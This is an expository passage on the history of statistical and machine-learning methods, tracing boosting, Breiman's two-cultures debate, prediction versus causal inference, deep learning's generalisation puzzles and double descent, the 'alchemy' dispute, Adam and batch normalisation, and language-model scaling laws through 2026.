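2. Fit a simple classifier, such as a tree with a single split, and add up the weights of the cases it gets wrong. Call this weighted error $\text{err}$.
3. Multiply the weights of those cases by $(1-\text{err})/\text{err}$, and rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
4. Repeat many times, then let the classifiers vote, each with strength $\log\frac{1-\text{err}}{\text{err}}$.

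Suppose there are ten equally weighted cases and the first classifier gets two wrong, so $\text{err} = 0.2$. Boosting multiplies the weights of those two cases by 4. After rescaling, the two cases have a weight of 0.25 each and the other eight have 0.0625 each. The first classifier's weighted error is now 50%, so the next classifier has to make different predictions to do better than chance.

Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2000), in *Additive Logistic Regression*, showed that statisticians already knew most of the ingredients. Let $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, let $F(x)$ be the running total of the votes, and consider the criterion

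$$J(F) = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-yF(x)}\big].$$

If $P$ is the probability that $y = 1$ for a given $x$, the criterion there equals $Pe^{-F} + (1-P)e^{F}$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$F(x) = \tfrac12\log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

Apart from the factor of a half, this is the quantity that logistic regression models as a weighted sum of the inputs.

Now add a new classifier $f$ with strength $c$. Each case's contribution to $J$ shrinks by a factor $e^{-c}$ if $f$ is right and grows by $e^{c}$ if it is wrong. With the current contributions as weights, the new total is proportional to

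$$(1-\text{err})\,e^{-c} + \text{err}\,e^{c},$$

which is smallest when $c = \tfrac12\log\frac{1-\text{err}}{\text{err}}$. In the example, $c$ is 0.69, so the weights of the two wrong cases double and the others halve. That is the same fourfold change as in AdaBoost, and halving the strength of every vote doesn't affect who wins.

AdaBoost is therefore a way to fit a logistic regression whose terms are small classifiers, adding one term at a time without adjusting the earlier ones. Friedman and his co-authors replaced AdaBoost's exponential criterion with the usual likelihood for yes-or-no outcomes, which is based on a noise model. Their version, LogitBoost, gave similar results.

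The *Annals of Statistics* printed the work as a special invited paper with a long discussion. Friedman and his colleagues had described boosting in terms of models that statisticians used every day. They had not supplied a missing proof, since computer scientists had already published bounds on boosting's generalisation error, though Friedman and his colleagues considered these too loose to matter in practice. This suggests that unfamiliarity kept statisticians away from some methods at least as much as the lack of a theorem did.

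Breiman, one of the discussants, had connected AdaBoost with the exponential criterion in earlier work. He praised the paper but thought it did not explain the main puzzle. In ordinary logistic regression, adding more and more variables eventually increases the errors on new data, but AdaBoost almost never overfitted, however long people ran it.

Breiman supported his objection with his own method, random forests, which also lets many trees vote but builds them without fitting a likelihood. Its error rate was lower than LogitBoost's on four of six data sets and slightly higher on the other two. He argued that if a method without the likelihood did as well, the likelihood could not be the main reason for boosting's success. He suspected that boosting worked because its classifiers were fairly accurate and made different mistakes, but he admitted that nobody had established this.

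Two other discussants, Peter Bühlmann and Bin Yu, offered part of an answer. In a simple simulation where they used boosting to predict a number, it began to overfit after six rounds. They thought such overfitting was probably less visible in classification, because the predicted class depends only on the sign of $F$. If the total vote drifts from 3 to 10, for example, the predicted class stays the same.

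### The two cultures

Breiman's own paper, a year later, was a much broader attack. He guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture and 2% to the algorithmic one, although he had no survey to support the figures. His central complaint was that conclusions drawn from fitting a data model are about the model's mechanism, which may differ from nature's.

For instance, to study whether a university paid women less, a well-known statistician fitted a linear regression of salary on gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The gender coefficient was statistically significant, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman objected that nobody had asked whether the data could answer the question or whether a linear model suited the data.

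Statisticians check a model with goodness-of-fit tests, which assess whether the data depart from the model by more than chance would allow, and with residual plots, which show the differences between the data and the model's predictions. Breiman argued that both are weak when there are many variables. When he simulated data with seven variables and a controlled amount of curvature, the standard tests did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme.

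This is hard because dividing each of seven variables into high and low gives $2^7 = 128$ combinations. With 500 observations, that leaves about four in each, too few to show much about the shape of the relationship. Peter Bickel and others also found in theoretical work that a test has little power unless the user specifies what kind of departure to look for. William Cleveland, a pioneer of residual analysis, conceded at a Berkeley seminar in 1993 that the method could not reveal a poor fit in more than four or five dimensions.

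If the checks are weak, many models will pass them. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses tell different stories about the same events. There are 142,506 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and usually many of the resulting regressions fit almost equally well but imply that different variables matter. Ripley had complained that neural networks fitted to the same data differ, but Breiman's example shows that ordinary regressions can too.

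### Forests and single trees

Breiman's remedy was to judge models by their accuracy on held-out data, and random forests were his main example. To grow each tree, the program draws a new sample from the training cases with replacement, as in the bootstrap, and considers only a few randomly chosen variables at each split. It grows perhaps 100 trees this way and predicts the class that gets the most votes from them.

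The randomness makes individual trees worse but also makes their mistakes less alike. If 101 trees are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Voting doesn't help if the trees all make the same mistakes, and real forests fall somewhere between these two cases.

For the smaller data sets, Breiman left out a random tenth of the cases, trained both methods on the rest, measured their errors on the omitted cases, and averaged the results of 100 repetitions. The larger data sets came with separate test sets.

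| Data set | Forest | Single tree |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| Diabetes | 24.2% | 25.3% |
| Glass | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Letters | 3.4% | 12.4% |
| Satellite images | 8.6% | 14.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 6.2% | 17.1% |

On the 5,000 test letters, the forest made about 170 mistakes and the tree about 620. The improvement on the diabetes data was tiny, and a single tree is a weak baseline. Breiman also compared forests with the methods in the StatLog project on four of its data sets. The forest ranked first on all four, but the other methods dated from 1994 or earlier.

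The digits are the most informative case because the forest did worse than a neural network that researchers had tailored to these images. The network misclassified 5.1% of the 2,007 digits, about 22 fewer than the forest. A standard forest treats the 256 pixels as unrelated variables and doesn't use information about which are neighbours. Geman and his colleagues had argued that designers should build in such knowledge, and it probably helped here.

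Breiman concluded that accuracy and simplicity conflict. He graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then finding out what the model had learned.

Breiman tried this on records of 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 died. Logistic regression had an error rate of 17.4%, and judging by its coefficients, variables 7 and 11 were the most important. But a regression using only those two was wrong 22.9% of the time, worse than the 20.6% error rate from predicting that every patient would survive.

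The forest's error rate was 12.3%. To find the variables its predictions depended on, Breiman scrambled the values of one variable at a time and measured how much the errors increased. Variables 12 and 17 stood out, and a forest using either one alone had an error rate of only 14.3%. The two were highly correlated, so either could be used in place of the other. The example supports his advice well, but it shows only which variables predict death, not which cause it.

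### The replies

David Cox, who disagreed most, called Breiman's picture of statistics a caricature with enough truth to be thought-provoking. He pointed out that articles in statistics journals illustrate techniques, while careful applied work appears in scientific journals or reports to clients. Cox wanted to start with a question and choose a model that expressed it. He thought poor data and poor study design limited most conclusions more than poor analysis did.

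Cox, the best-known defender of data models in the discussion, strongly preferred them but did not want to exclude methods that lacked one. He wrote that it would be "impoverished and extremely unhistorical" to leave out Breiman's kind of work for lacking an explicit basis in probability. He also accepted, "somewhat against the grain", that a purely empirical approach is sometimes better, for instance in forecasting floods.

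Efron wrote that the prediction culture around Stanford was a lot bigger than 2%. He worried that complicated methods are harder to criticise than simple ones, and thought statisticians were good at clarifying the basis of new methods, as Friedman and his co-authors had done for boosting. He saw Breiman's successes as a reason to do more theory.

Bruce Hoadley came from Fair, Isaac, a company that rates borrowers, where engineers had used the algorithmic approach since the 1960s. They might derive 10,000 features from 24 numbers, a customer's monthly bills and payments over a year. They didn't test whether the weights were statistically significant, because they judged a model by its performance on a test sample.

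Hoadley once fitted a logistic regression with 162 weights, only one of which was significant by the usual test. He kept the variables, although the textbook approach would have been to delete most of them. The model slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. It also beat a smaller conventional model on samples taken one, two and three years later. The same formula can evidently belong to either culture, depending on how people choose and judge it.

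Hoadley disagreed with Breiman about simplicity. His clients, and sometimes lawyers and regulators, had to understand the scores, and he found that interpretable models could be very accurate. Emanuel Parzen of Texas A&M University largely supported Breiman, but he thought statistics had many cultures and urged statisticians to use as many of them as possible.

In his rejoinder, Breiman conceded more to Cox than his paper had suggested he would. He agreed that when data are scarce and a decision is necessary, it is reasonable to use a model that combines the data with scientific knowledge. But he rejected Cox's account of mainstream statistics. He guessed that people who ran standard software packages outnumbered careful model builders like Cox by at least 100 to 1.

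### Prediction and causes

The most important reply, from Cox and Efron, was that prediction alone is seldom the goal, because most studies aim to find causes or understand a process. Efron contrasted the post office, which accepts any program that reads addresses correctly, with a doctor who studies hepatitis patients partly to understand the disease.

Nobody in the discussion tried to measure how often prediction is enough, and the answer depends on whose work one counts. Credit scoring, for example, was a large business built on prediction. Olshen, another of CART's inventors, generally preferred Cox's approach but sided with Breiman on the analysis of survival times, where predicting how long the next patient will live matters far more than testing a hypothesis about past patients.

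Olshen and two colleagues had used records of 42,648 hospital discharges to predict which patients treated for substance abuse would return. Their paper "ran afoul of the editor of a major statistical journal", and they never submitted it elsewhere. Olshen doesn't give the editor's reasons, but the paper used a standard data model, so the lack of one can't have been among them.

Cox and Efron were right that accurate prediction does not reveal causes. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, with these results.

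| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 80 patients, 40% die | 20 patients, 50% die |
| Mild cases | 20 patients, 5% die | 80 patients, 10% die |
| All cases | 100 patients, 33% die | 100 patients, 18% die |

A program whose only input is whether a patient took the drug will correctly predict that treated patients are more likely to die. Its predictions will remain accurate on any test set from the same hospital. But the drug reduces deaths in both groups, by 7.5 percentage points on average.

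A logistic regression on the same information would make the same mistake, even though it would also give a confidence interval. Getting the right answer requires knowing that severity influenced the doctors' choice, and neither a noise model nor a test set provides that information. Judea Pearl (2020), a computer scientist known for his work on causation, made this point in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*. He had first thought that Breiman was contrasting descriptions of data with models of how nature produces them, but on rereading the paper he concluded that Breiman was contrasting two ways of describing data, neither of them causal.

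So the reply shows the limits of algorithmic models, but not that the usual data models do better. Breiman answered that if a model predicts barely better than a trivial rule, we can't put much faith in the causes it identifies. That is a sensible warning about weak models, but the drug example shows that a model can predict reliably and still suggest the wrong cause.

Pearl proposed using a causal model to determine what to compare, after which an opaque algorithm could safely make the predictions. Bradic and Zhu (2021) tested something similar on simulated data in *Comments on Leo Breiman's paper "Statistical Modeling"*. They used random forests to predict each person's outcome and chance of treatment, then combined these predictions in a standard estimate of the treatment's effect.

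Their 95% intervals should have contained the true effect 95% of the time. With two background variables, the actual rate rose from 83.5% for 1,000 people to 94% for 6,000. With twenty variables, it fell from 56.6% to 32.5%, and in a different simulation with 200 variables, it fell from 18.5% to 0.1%. The rate fell because more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

Bradic and Zhu did not know why. In the last simulation, each outcome depended linearly on only two of the 200 variables, which suits some regression methods much better than forests. The results are therefore a reason for caution about forests, but they don't show that every algorithmic method would fail. They do show that Pearl's word "safely" was too optimistic.

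### Prediction without attribution

Efron returned to the debate almost two decades later and conceded that Breiman had been "more prescient than me". In *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, Efron (2020) separated three tasks: prediction of new cases, estimation of the underlying relationship, and attribution of that relationship to particular variables.

Bradley Efron argued in 2020 that prediction is easier than estimation or attribution, which means identifying the variables that matter. When measurements are normally distributed, the median is a much less precise estimate of the true centre than the mean. But when either is used to predict the next measurement from 25 earlier ones, the median is only 2% worse, because most of the error comes from the new measurement itself. A crude method may therefore predict nearly as well as an excellent one.

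His main experiment used the activity of 6,033 genes in 102 men, about half of whom had prostate cancer. He trained a random forest on 51 of the men, and it misclassified only one of the other 51. Then he tried to find the genes responsible.

Efron removed the gene that the forest ranked as most important and trained it again. This time it made no mistakes. He then removed all 348 genes that the original forest had used, and the retrained forest again made none. It used 364 other genes, and when he removed those too, the next forest made one mistake. The forests could be used to predict who had cancer, but the importance ranking could not identify any gene as necessary.

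This is possible when many variables each carry a little information. Suppose 400 independent genes each differ between patients and healthy men by 0.3 standard deviations. A rule that uses one gene is wrong 44% of the time, but a rule that adds up all 400 is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. A rule that adds up any 200 of them is still wrong less than 2% of the time.

Those genes are hard to find. With about 50 men in each group, a difference of 0.3 is one and a half standard errors, and more than 700 of the other genes would show a difference at least that large by chance. A real program has to learn from such data which genes to add up, so it would do worse than these figures. But it can still work if it includes many useless genes.

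Efron then trained the forest on the men with the lowest identification numbers and tested it on those with the highest, instead of dividing them at random, and the number of mistakes rose from one to twelve. He suspected that the men had joined the study in numerical order and that laboratory methods had changed slightly during it. A random split would hide such a change by putting early and late cases in both halves. Cox had warned in 2001 that prediction often takes place under conditions different from those of the data, and here a small difference may have been enough to cause the additional mistakes.

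Forests also don't always bring large gains. On records of 812 very sick newborns, Efron reported cross-validated error rates of 20% for a traditional logistic regression, 18% for a single tree and 17% for a forest. He considered the new algorithms a powerful addition to statistics, but thought they needed much more development before scientists could use them routinely. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2020) replied in *Discussion of Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution by Bradley Efron* that they saw "more of a continuum" between the old methods and the new.

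### Twenty years after Breiman's paper

Several statisticians reassessed Breiman's paper around its twentieth anniversary. Bradic and Zhu opened under the heading "Breiman was right" and listed the field's work since then, including theory for random forests and boosting. Hooker and Mentch found the division between the cultures "far more ephemeral" than in 2001, largely because data modellers had adopted algorithmic methods. They added that the same work had exposed the limits of putting prediction first.

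Robert Kass (2021), a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, disagreed with Breiman in *The Two Cultures*. He accepted that Breiman's warning had come at about the right time, but thought Breiman had mistaken one part of science for the whole. Breiman had also criticised models for failing to describe real mechanisms. Kass replied that good statisticians treat models as approximations and try hard to find where they fail. He added that testing on held-out data assumes that future cases will resemble the present ones, which he called a "staggeringly strange" assumption in most scientific settings.

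His example of good practice was a 1964 study by Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace. They investigated whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written twelve disputed essays in *The Federalist*, a 1780s collection supporting the US Constitution. They modelled how often each man used 165 chosen words, estimated the rates from 70 essays of known authorship, and checked at length whether odd words or false assumptions could have misled them. The evidence favoured Madison decisively for ten of the disputed essays and strongly for the other two.

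The study is a good answer to the charge that data models are useless for hard classification problems, but a weaker one to Breiman's complaint about everyday practice. Its checks filled much of a book, and Kass conceded that we can't expect every study to be so thorough.

Kass criticized Breiman's paper but agreed that statisticians were too timid. In 2009 he and Emery Brown wrote that teachers of statistics were instilling "excessive cautiousness" in their students, who seemed afraid that colleagues would pounce on flaws in their analyses. This supports the idea that distrust held statisticians back, but the students feared mistakes of any kind, which is a broader worry than the lack of a proof or a noise model.

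## Deep learning works before it is explained, 2006 to 2026

Machine learning researchers had also come to value theorems. Around 2000 their favourite methods were support vector machines and other methods that minimise a convex, or bowl-shaped, function. Any minimum that a program finds on such a function is the lowest point, so two people with the same data get the same answer. Networks with hidden layers have many local minima, so there is no such guarantee for them.

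Patrice Simard and two colleagues at Microsoft recalled in 2003 that the organisers of the NIPS conference had noticed a pattern in which papers were accepted in 2000. Papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely than others to get in, while papers on support vector machines were more likely. The network papers may have been worse that year. Simard's group nevertheless trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, and it got 0.4% of the MNIST test digits wrong, the lowest error rate anyone had published.

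The guarantee for support vector machines also covered less than it seemed to. Training finds the best boundary for a given measure of similarity between cases, but somebody has to choose that measure. For photographs, researchers usually gave the support vector machine features they had designed by hand, such as the directions of the edges in each small patch, and no theorem covered the choice of those features.

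In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh revived interest in networks with many layers, an approach soon called deep learning. They trained the layers one at a time before adjusting the whole network. They proved that, under certain conditions, each new layer improves a lower limit on the probability the network assigns to the data, but practical networks usually did not meet those conditions.

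Reviewers could still be hostile to such work six years later. Yann LeCun and his colleagues at New York University had trained a convolutional network to label every pixel of a photograph as road, tree, building and so on. In early 2012 they withdrew their paper from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, after bad reviews. LeCun wrote to one of the organisers that the network had beaten all published results on three standard collections of images and ran much faster than its rivals. He was amazed that the reviewers objected to the network learning its features.

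This is LeCun's side of the story, but if he was right, good scores on shared test sets were sometimes not enough even in a field that relied on them. The complaint he reported also had little to do with proofs or noise models, since hand-designed features had neither. The conference did not exclude the subject, since Fergus, Lee and colleagues (2012) offered a full-day tutorial there that June, *Deep Learning Methods for Vision*. The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted LeCun's paper.

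### ImageNet in 2012

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton at Toronto built the network that won the ImageNet competition that autumn. It had eight layers and about 60 million weights, and it learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. A program could name five categories for each test photograph, and the judges counted an error if none was right. The Toronto entry, which averaged several networks, had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features.

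With 100,000 test photographs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.4 percentage points, so the 11-point lead was not luck. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton later credited the result with the rapid adoption of deep learning in computer vision. Nobody had proved that training would find good weights, or that a network with 60 million weights would not overfit. Backpropagation and convolutional networks were decades old. The data set was new, as were graphics processors fast enough to finish the training in about six days.

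LeCun and his co-authors also wrote that most researchers in vision and machine learning had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until the ImageNet result. Jürgen Schmidhuber calls this misleading in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*. Convolutional networks from his own group had won a traffic sign contest in 2011. Their error rate was half that of human readers and a third that of the nearest rival program. Both sides were defending their own place in the history, but the revival was visible before ImageNet. *Deep Learning 2012*, a post on a machine learning blog, lists wide adoption in speech recognition among that year's successes, and an earlier post on the same blog reported four neural network sessions at a 2011 conference.

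### Networks that fit random labels

The success was hard to reconcile with learning theory. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis bound puts no useful limit on the error a network makes on new data if the network can label its training data in every possible way. A defender of the theory could reply that training never reaches most of those labellings. Chiyuan Zhang and four colleagues tested this claim in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016).

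"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" (2016) describes an experiment on CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 training photographs come in ten categories. The researchers replaced every label with a random one, so that there was no pattern to learn, and trained standard networks with the same settings used for the true labels. The networks quickly fitted the random labels perfectly, but they were wrong on 90% of new photographs, the same as guessing. They could even fit random labels on images made of random pixels.

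With the true labels, one of these networks got about 89% of the test photographs right. When the researchers switched off the usual methods for preventing overfitting, such as weight decay, it still got about 86%. Those methods helped a little, but they couldn't be the main reason the network worked.

Rademacher complexity, a common measure of a network's capacity, is how well the network can fit random labels of +1 and −1, on average. If the network can fit all of them, the measure takes its highest value, 1, and the theorem that uses it to bound the error rate gives a bound of 100% or more, which every network satisfies. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018), a review, concludes that in most cases the measure is too weak to capture what deep networks do.

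*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the defender's reply fails. If training could reach only a small class of simple rules, the error on the training data would be close to the error on new data, whatever the labels. With random labels, the error on new data has to be 90%, so the training error would also have to be near 90%, but it was zero.

This rules out any explanation based only on which rules the network could have learned. An explanation based on the rule it did learn is still possible, since a network fitted to true labels may be simpler than one fitted to random labels. The puzzle was not entirely new. Classification by the single nearest neighbour also fits any labels perfectly, because each training case is its own nearest neighbour, and Cover and Hart had proved in 1967 that it works well on large samples. Theorists had no comparable account of deep networks,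 which were by then in wide use.

### Double descent

In 1995, Breiman asked why neural networks with so many parameters don't overfit. Ordinary least squares provides a partial answer, and Breiman had worked out half of it himself.

Suppose an outcome is the sum of 100 independent, normally distributed variables, each with variance 1. An analyst has 40 observations and uses only $p$ of the variables, so the others act as noise with variance $100-p$. In 1983 Breiman and David Freedman analysed problems of this kind. For $p$ up to 38, the expected squared error on a new case is

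$$(100-p)\,\frac{39}{39-p}.$$

Breiman and Freedman did not go past 40 variables, where infinitely many sets of weights fit the 40 observations exactly. Mikhail Belkin, Daniel Hsu and Ji Xu did so in 2019, choosing the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. For $p$ of 42 or more, the expected error is

$$(p-40) + (100-p)\,\frac{p-1}{p-41}.$$

| Variables used | Expected squared error |
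|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 164 |
| 38 | 2,418 |
| 42 | 2,380 |
| 60 | 144 |
| 80 | 81 |
| 100 | 60 |

Near 40 variables, there is almost no choice of weights, and they must be huge for the fit to pass through noisy values. With many more variables, many sets of weights fit exactly, and the smallest of these are much smaller than the weights needed near 40. Belkin, Hsu and two colleagues named the pattern double descent because the error usually falls, rises to a peak and falls again. The first descent is missing here because every variable is equally weak.

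Physicists had found such a peak in simple networks around 1990. Geman and his colleagues saw variance dip in their largest networks and attributed this to complications of training, but it may have been the decline past such a peak.

Statisticians took up the problem quickly. Trevor Hastie, Andrea Montanari, Saharon Rosset and Ryan Tibshirani published an analysis in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2022. In their basic setting, a well-chosen penalty on large weights does at least as well as the exact fit and removes the peak. The old advice to regularise therefore still held, but it was no longer necessary to keep the number of weights well below the number of observations.

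### Fitting noise without harm

An exact fit to noisy data can be harmless, but it was not for the four points from the beginning, (1, 1.1), (2, 1.9), (3, 3.2) and (4, 3.8). The cubic curve through all four predicts 2.5 at $x=5$, where the measurement was 5.6.

Now predict with $wx$, and also give each observation a private variable that is 1 for that observation and 0 for every other case. There are five weights for four points, so many exact fits exist. In each of them, the private weight must equal whatever error $wx$ leaves on its point. The fit with the smallest sum of squared weights therefore minimises

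$$w^2 + \sum_i (y_i - wx_i)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w = \frac{\sum x_iy_i}{\sum x_i^2 + 1} = \frac{29.7}{31} \approx 0.96.$$

This is weight decay with $\lambda = 1$, although nobody added a penalty explicitly. The errors on the four points are zero, and the prediction at $x=5$ is 4.79, close to the 4.85 from the ordinary straight line. A new case has none of the variables attached to the private weights, so the noise they absorb doesn't affect its prediction. Gradient descent that starts with all the weights at zero reaches the same solution.

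Real data have no private variables, but a great many weak, unrelated variables have nearly the same effect. In 2020, Peter Bartlett, Philip Long, Gábor Lugosi and Alexander Tsigler worked out when overfitting in linear regression is "benign". Roughly, the data must vary weakly in far more directions than there are observations. Otherwise, an exact fit can predict as badly as the cubic. Theorists have extended such results to some simple networks, but it is much harder to establish whether a large image or language network meets similar conditions.

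### The charge of alchemy

By then the lack of explanations had caused a public quarrel. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht won a NIPS prize for a ten-year-old paper, and Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning "has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He meant that researchers relied on tricks that worked but that nobody understood. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes him saying that alchemy is fine "if you're building photo-sharing services", but he thought machine learning had become too important in society for that.

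Rahimi wanted practical checks as well as theorems. He and several colleagues later proposed some that any laboratory could run, such as removing the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether the rest still works.

LeCun replied within days in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that engineering has almost always come before the theory that explains it, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) takes its title from LeCun's comparison of people who use only well-understood methods to someone who looks for lost keys where the light is best.

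LeCun also said that the demand for guarantees had led machine learning researchers to neglect neural networks for more than a decade, despite good evidence that they worked. Friedman had made the same complaint about statisticians. The NIPS acceptance figures support LeCun's account, but his own work was among the research neglected, and the computers and data sets available before about 2010 made it harder to show what networks could do.

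Two popular methods of the time make a fair test of the quarrel.

### Adam's faulty proof

Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam in 2014 as a refinement of the gradient rule. For each weight $w$ with gradient $g$, it keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \gamma\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}.$$

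Adam divides by $\sqrt{v}$, which gives weights with small gradients larger steps than they would otherwise take. The Adam paper included a proof of convergence for convex problems. Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar showed in 2018 that the proof was wrong and gave simple convex problems on which Adam converges to the worst possible answer.

Suppose a weight must stay between −1 and 1, and its gradients repeat the pattern 3, −1, −1. They add up to +1, so the weight should go down to −1, and ordinary gradient descent takes it there. Adam with $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 0.1$ takes it to +1 instead. Adam divides each gradient by $\sqrt{v}$, which after a few rounds is about 2.86, 1.31 and 1.04 at the three steps. The large gradient increases its own divisor, so it moves the weight much less than three times as far as the small ones do. With step size $\gamma$, the moves are $-1.05\gamma$,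 $+0.76\gamma$ and $+0.97\gamma$, so the weight rises by $0.68\gamma$ each round.

Reddi and his colleagues fixed this by dividing by the largest $\sqrt{v}$ so far, which makes the moves add up to about $-0.35\gamma$, in the right direction. Most engineers kept the original Adam. They normally set $\beta_2$ to about 0.999, which averages over so many steps that Adam gets this example right. For any fixed settings in the usual range, Adam fails on some other problem, but Yushun Zhang and colleagues proved in 2022 that it ends up near a point with zero gradient if $\beta_2$ is large enough for the problem.

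Adam worked in ordinary use even though its convergence proof was flawed. The proof also covered only convex problems, so it had never applied to neural networks. Between 2014 and 2018, the theorem seems to have done little for Adam's users except reassure them. They learned more from the counterexample, because it showed which setting mattered.

### Batch normalisation's wrong explanation

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced batch normalisation in 2015. During training, it standardises the values each unit produces over a small batch of examples. If a unit gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation about 2.24, so the values become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, which the network can then rescale. On ImageNet, the method let a network reach the same accuracy as it had without it in a fourteenth of the training steps.

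Ioffe and Szegedy argued that each layer normally has to keep adapting because the layers below it keep changing its inputs. They called this change internal covariate shift and said that batch normalisation works by reducing it. In his speech, Rahimi singled out this explanation and asked what theorem or experiment supported it.

The next year, Shibani Santurkar, Dimitris Tsipras, Andrew Ilyas and Aleksander Madry of MIT tested the explanation by adding random noise after the normalisation, with a mean and variance that changed at every step. The layers received less stable values than in a network without normalisation, but the network trained almost as fast as it did without the noise. Santurkar and her colleagues proposed instead that normalisation makes the gradient change less abruptly, so larger steps are safe. They supported this with measurements and theorems about simplified cases.

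LeCun was right that it would have been a mistake to give up either method until somebody understood it. Rahimi was also right to criticise the explanations. Researchers repeated the explanation for batch normalisation for three years before a fairly simple experiment undermined it. Rahimi's weaker demand, that people test their explanations, would have taken practitioners very little effort.

### Scaling laws

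Researchers also responded to the lack of theory by measuring how networks behave and extrapolating. In 1993, Corinna Cortes, Vapnik and others at Bell Laboratories used a classifier's results on small training sets to predict how it would do with a large one. Researchers have since applied the same method to language models across many orders of magnitude of scale.

They measure the loss, or log-perplexity, which is the natural logarithm of the perplexity that Jelinek's group used. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that it is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that came next. If the model gave three such tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22)/3 = 0.77, and the perplexity is $e^{0.77}$, or about 2.2.

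A language model's training loss is minus the average log-likelihood, which a statistician would recognise. The model is therefore an explicit probability model for text, though its builders judge it by its predictions and don't assume that people write by drawing words from it.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the loss falls as a power of the computation used in training, $L \propto C^{-0.05}$. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89. The measurements fit this law closely, but the advice drawn from the study, to spend most extra computation on larger models, was partly wrong. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the training data should grow as fast as the model. Their model with 70 billion weights beat one with 280 billion that had used about the same computation.

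In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) for tracking the loss across the industry, and published the company's own figures, measured on a held-out part of its code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

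Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the loss figures for the evaluation organisation METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and takes one year at the new rate.

Progress did not slow as standard scaling laws would have led people to expect, because engineers kept changing their data and methods. Those laws describe what happens when engineers scale up training without such changes. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's published methods and data sets. They found that between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient.

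The new figures have weaknesses. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the held-out set was small and that the figures may not have been corrected for a change in how the models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact, though the post's author doubts it. The loss also barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because progress in that time came mostly from later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after the first stage of training, but notes that the loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

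No one can derive a model's abilities from its loss either. Researchers built a model with a loss of about 0.76, and only then learned that mathematical discoveries begin at that level.

### A theory in the style of physics

Simon, Kunin and colleagues are more hopeful in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). They think a theory is emerging, which they call learning mechanics. It is meant to predict average behaviour accurately, whereas Vapnik and Chervonenkis sought bounds that hold in the worst case. They concede that engineers still train networks with methods found mainly by trial and error, and that "theory plays little role" in daily practice.

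One of their examples concerns stability. On a bowl with curvature $c$, gradient descent with step size $\gamma$ converges only if $\gamma c < 2$. This is why Adaline's error grew with a step above 0.5 when the input was 2, which made the curvature 4. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen, one of the co-authors, and colleagues trained networks using all the data at every step. The sharpest curvature rose to about $2/\gamma$ and hovered there, while the loss kept falling unevenly. The textbook guarantee requires the curvature to stay below that limit, so the networks kept learning where the guarantee no longer applies.

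Theory has also saved engineers money. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out in 2022 how step sizes and starting weights should change as a network gets wider, so that an engineer can tune a small network and reuse the settings on a large one. They tuned a model with 40 million weights and used the settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The tuning cost about 7% as much as training the large model once.

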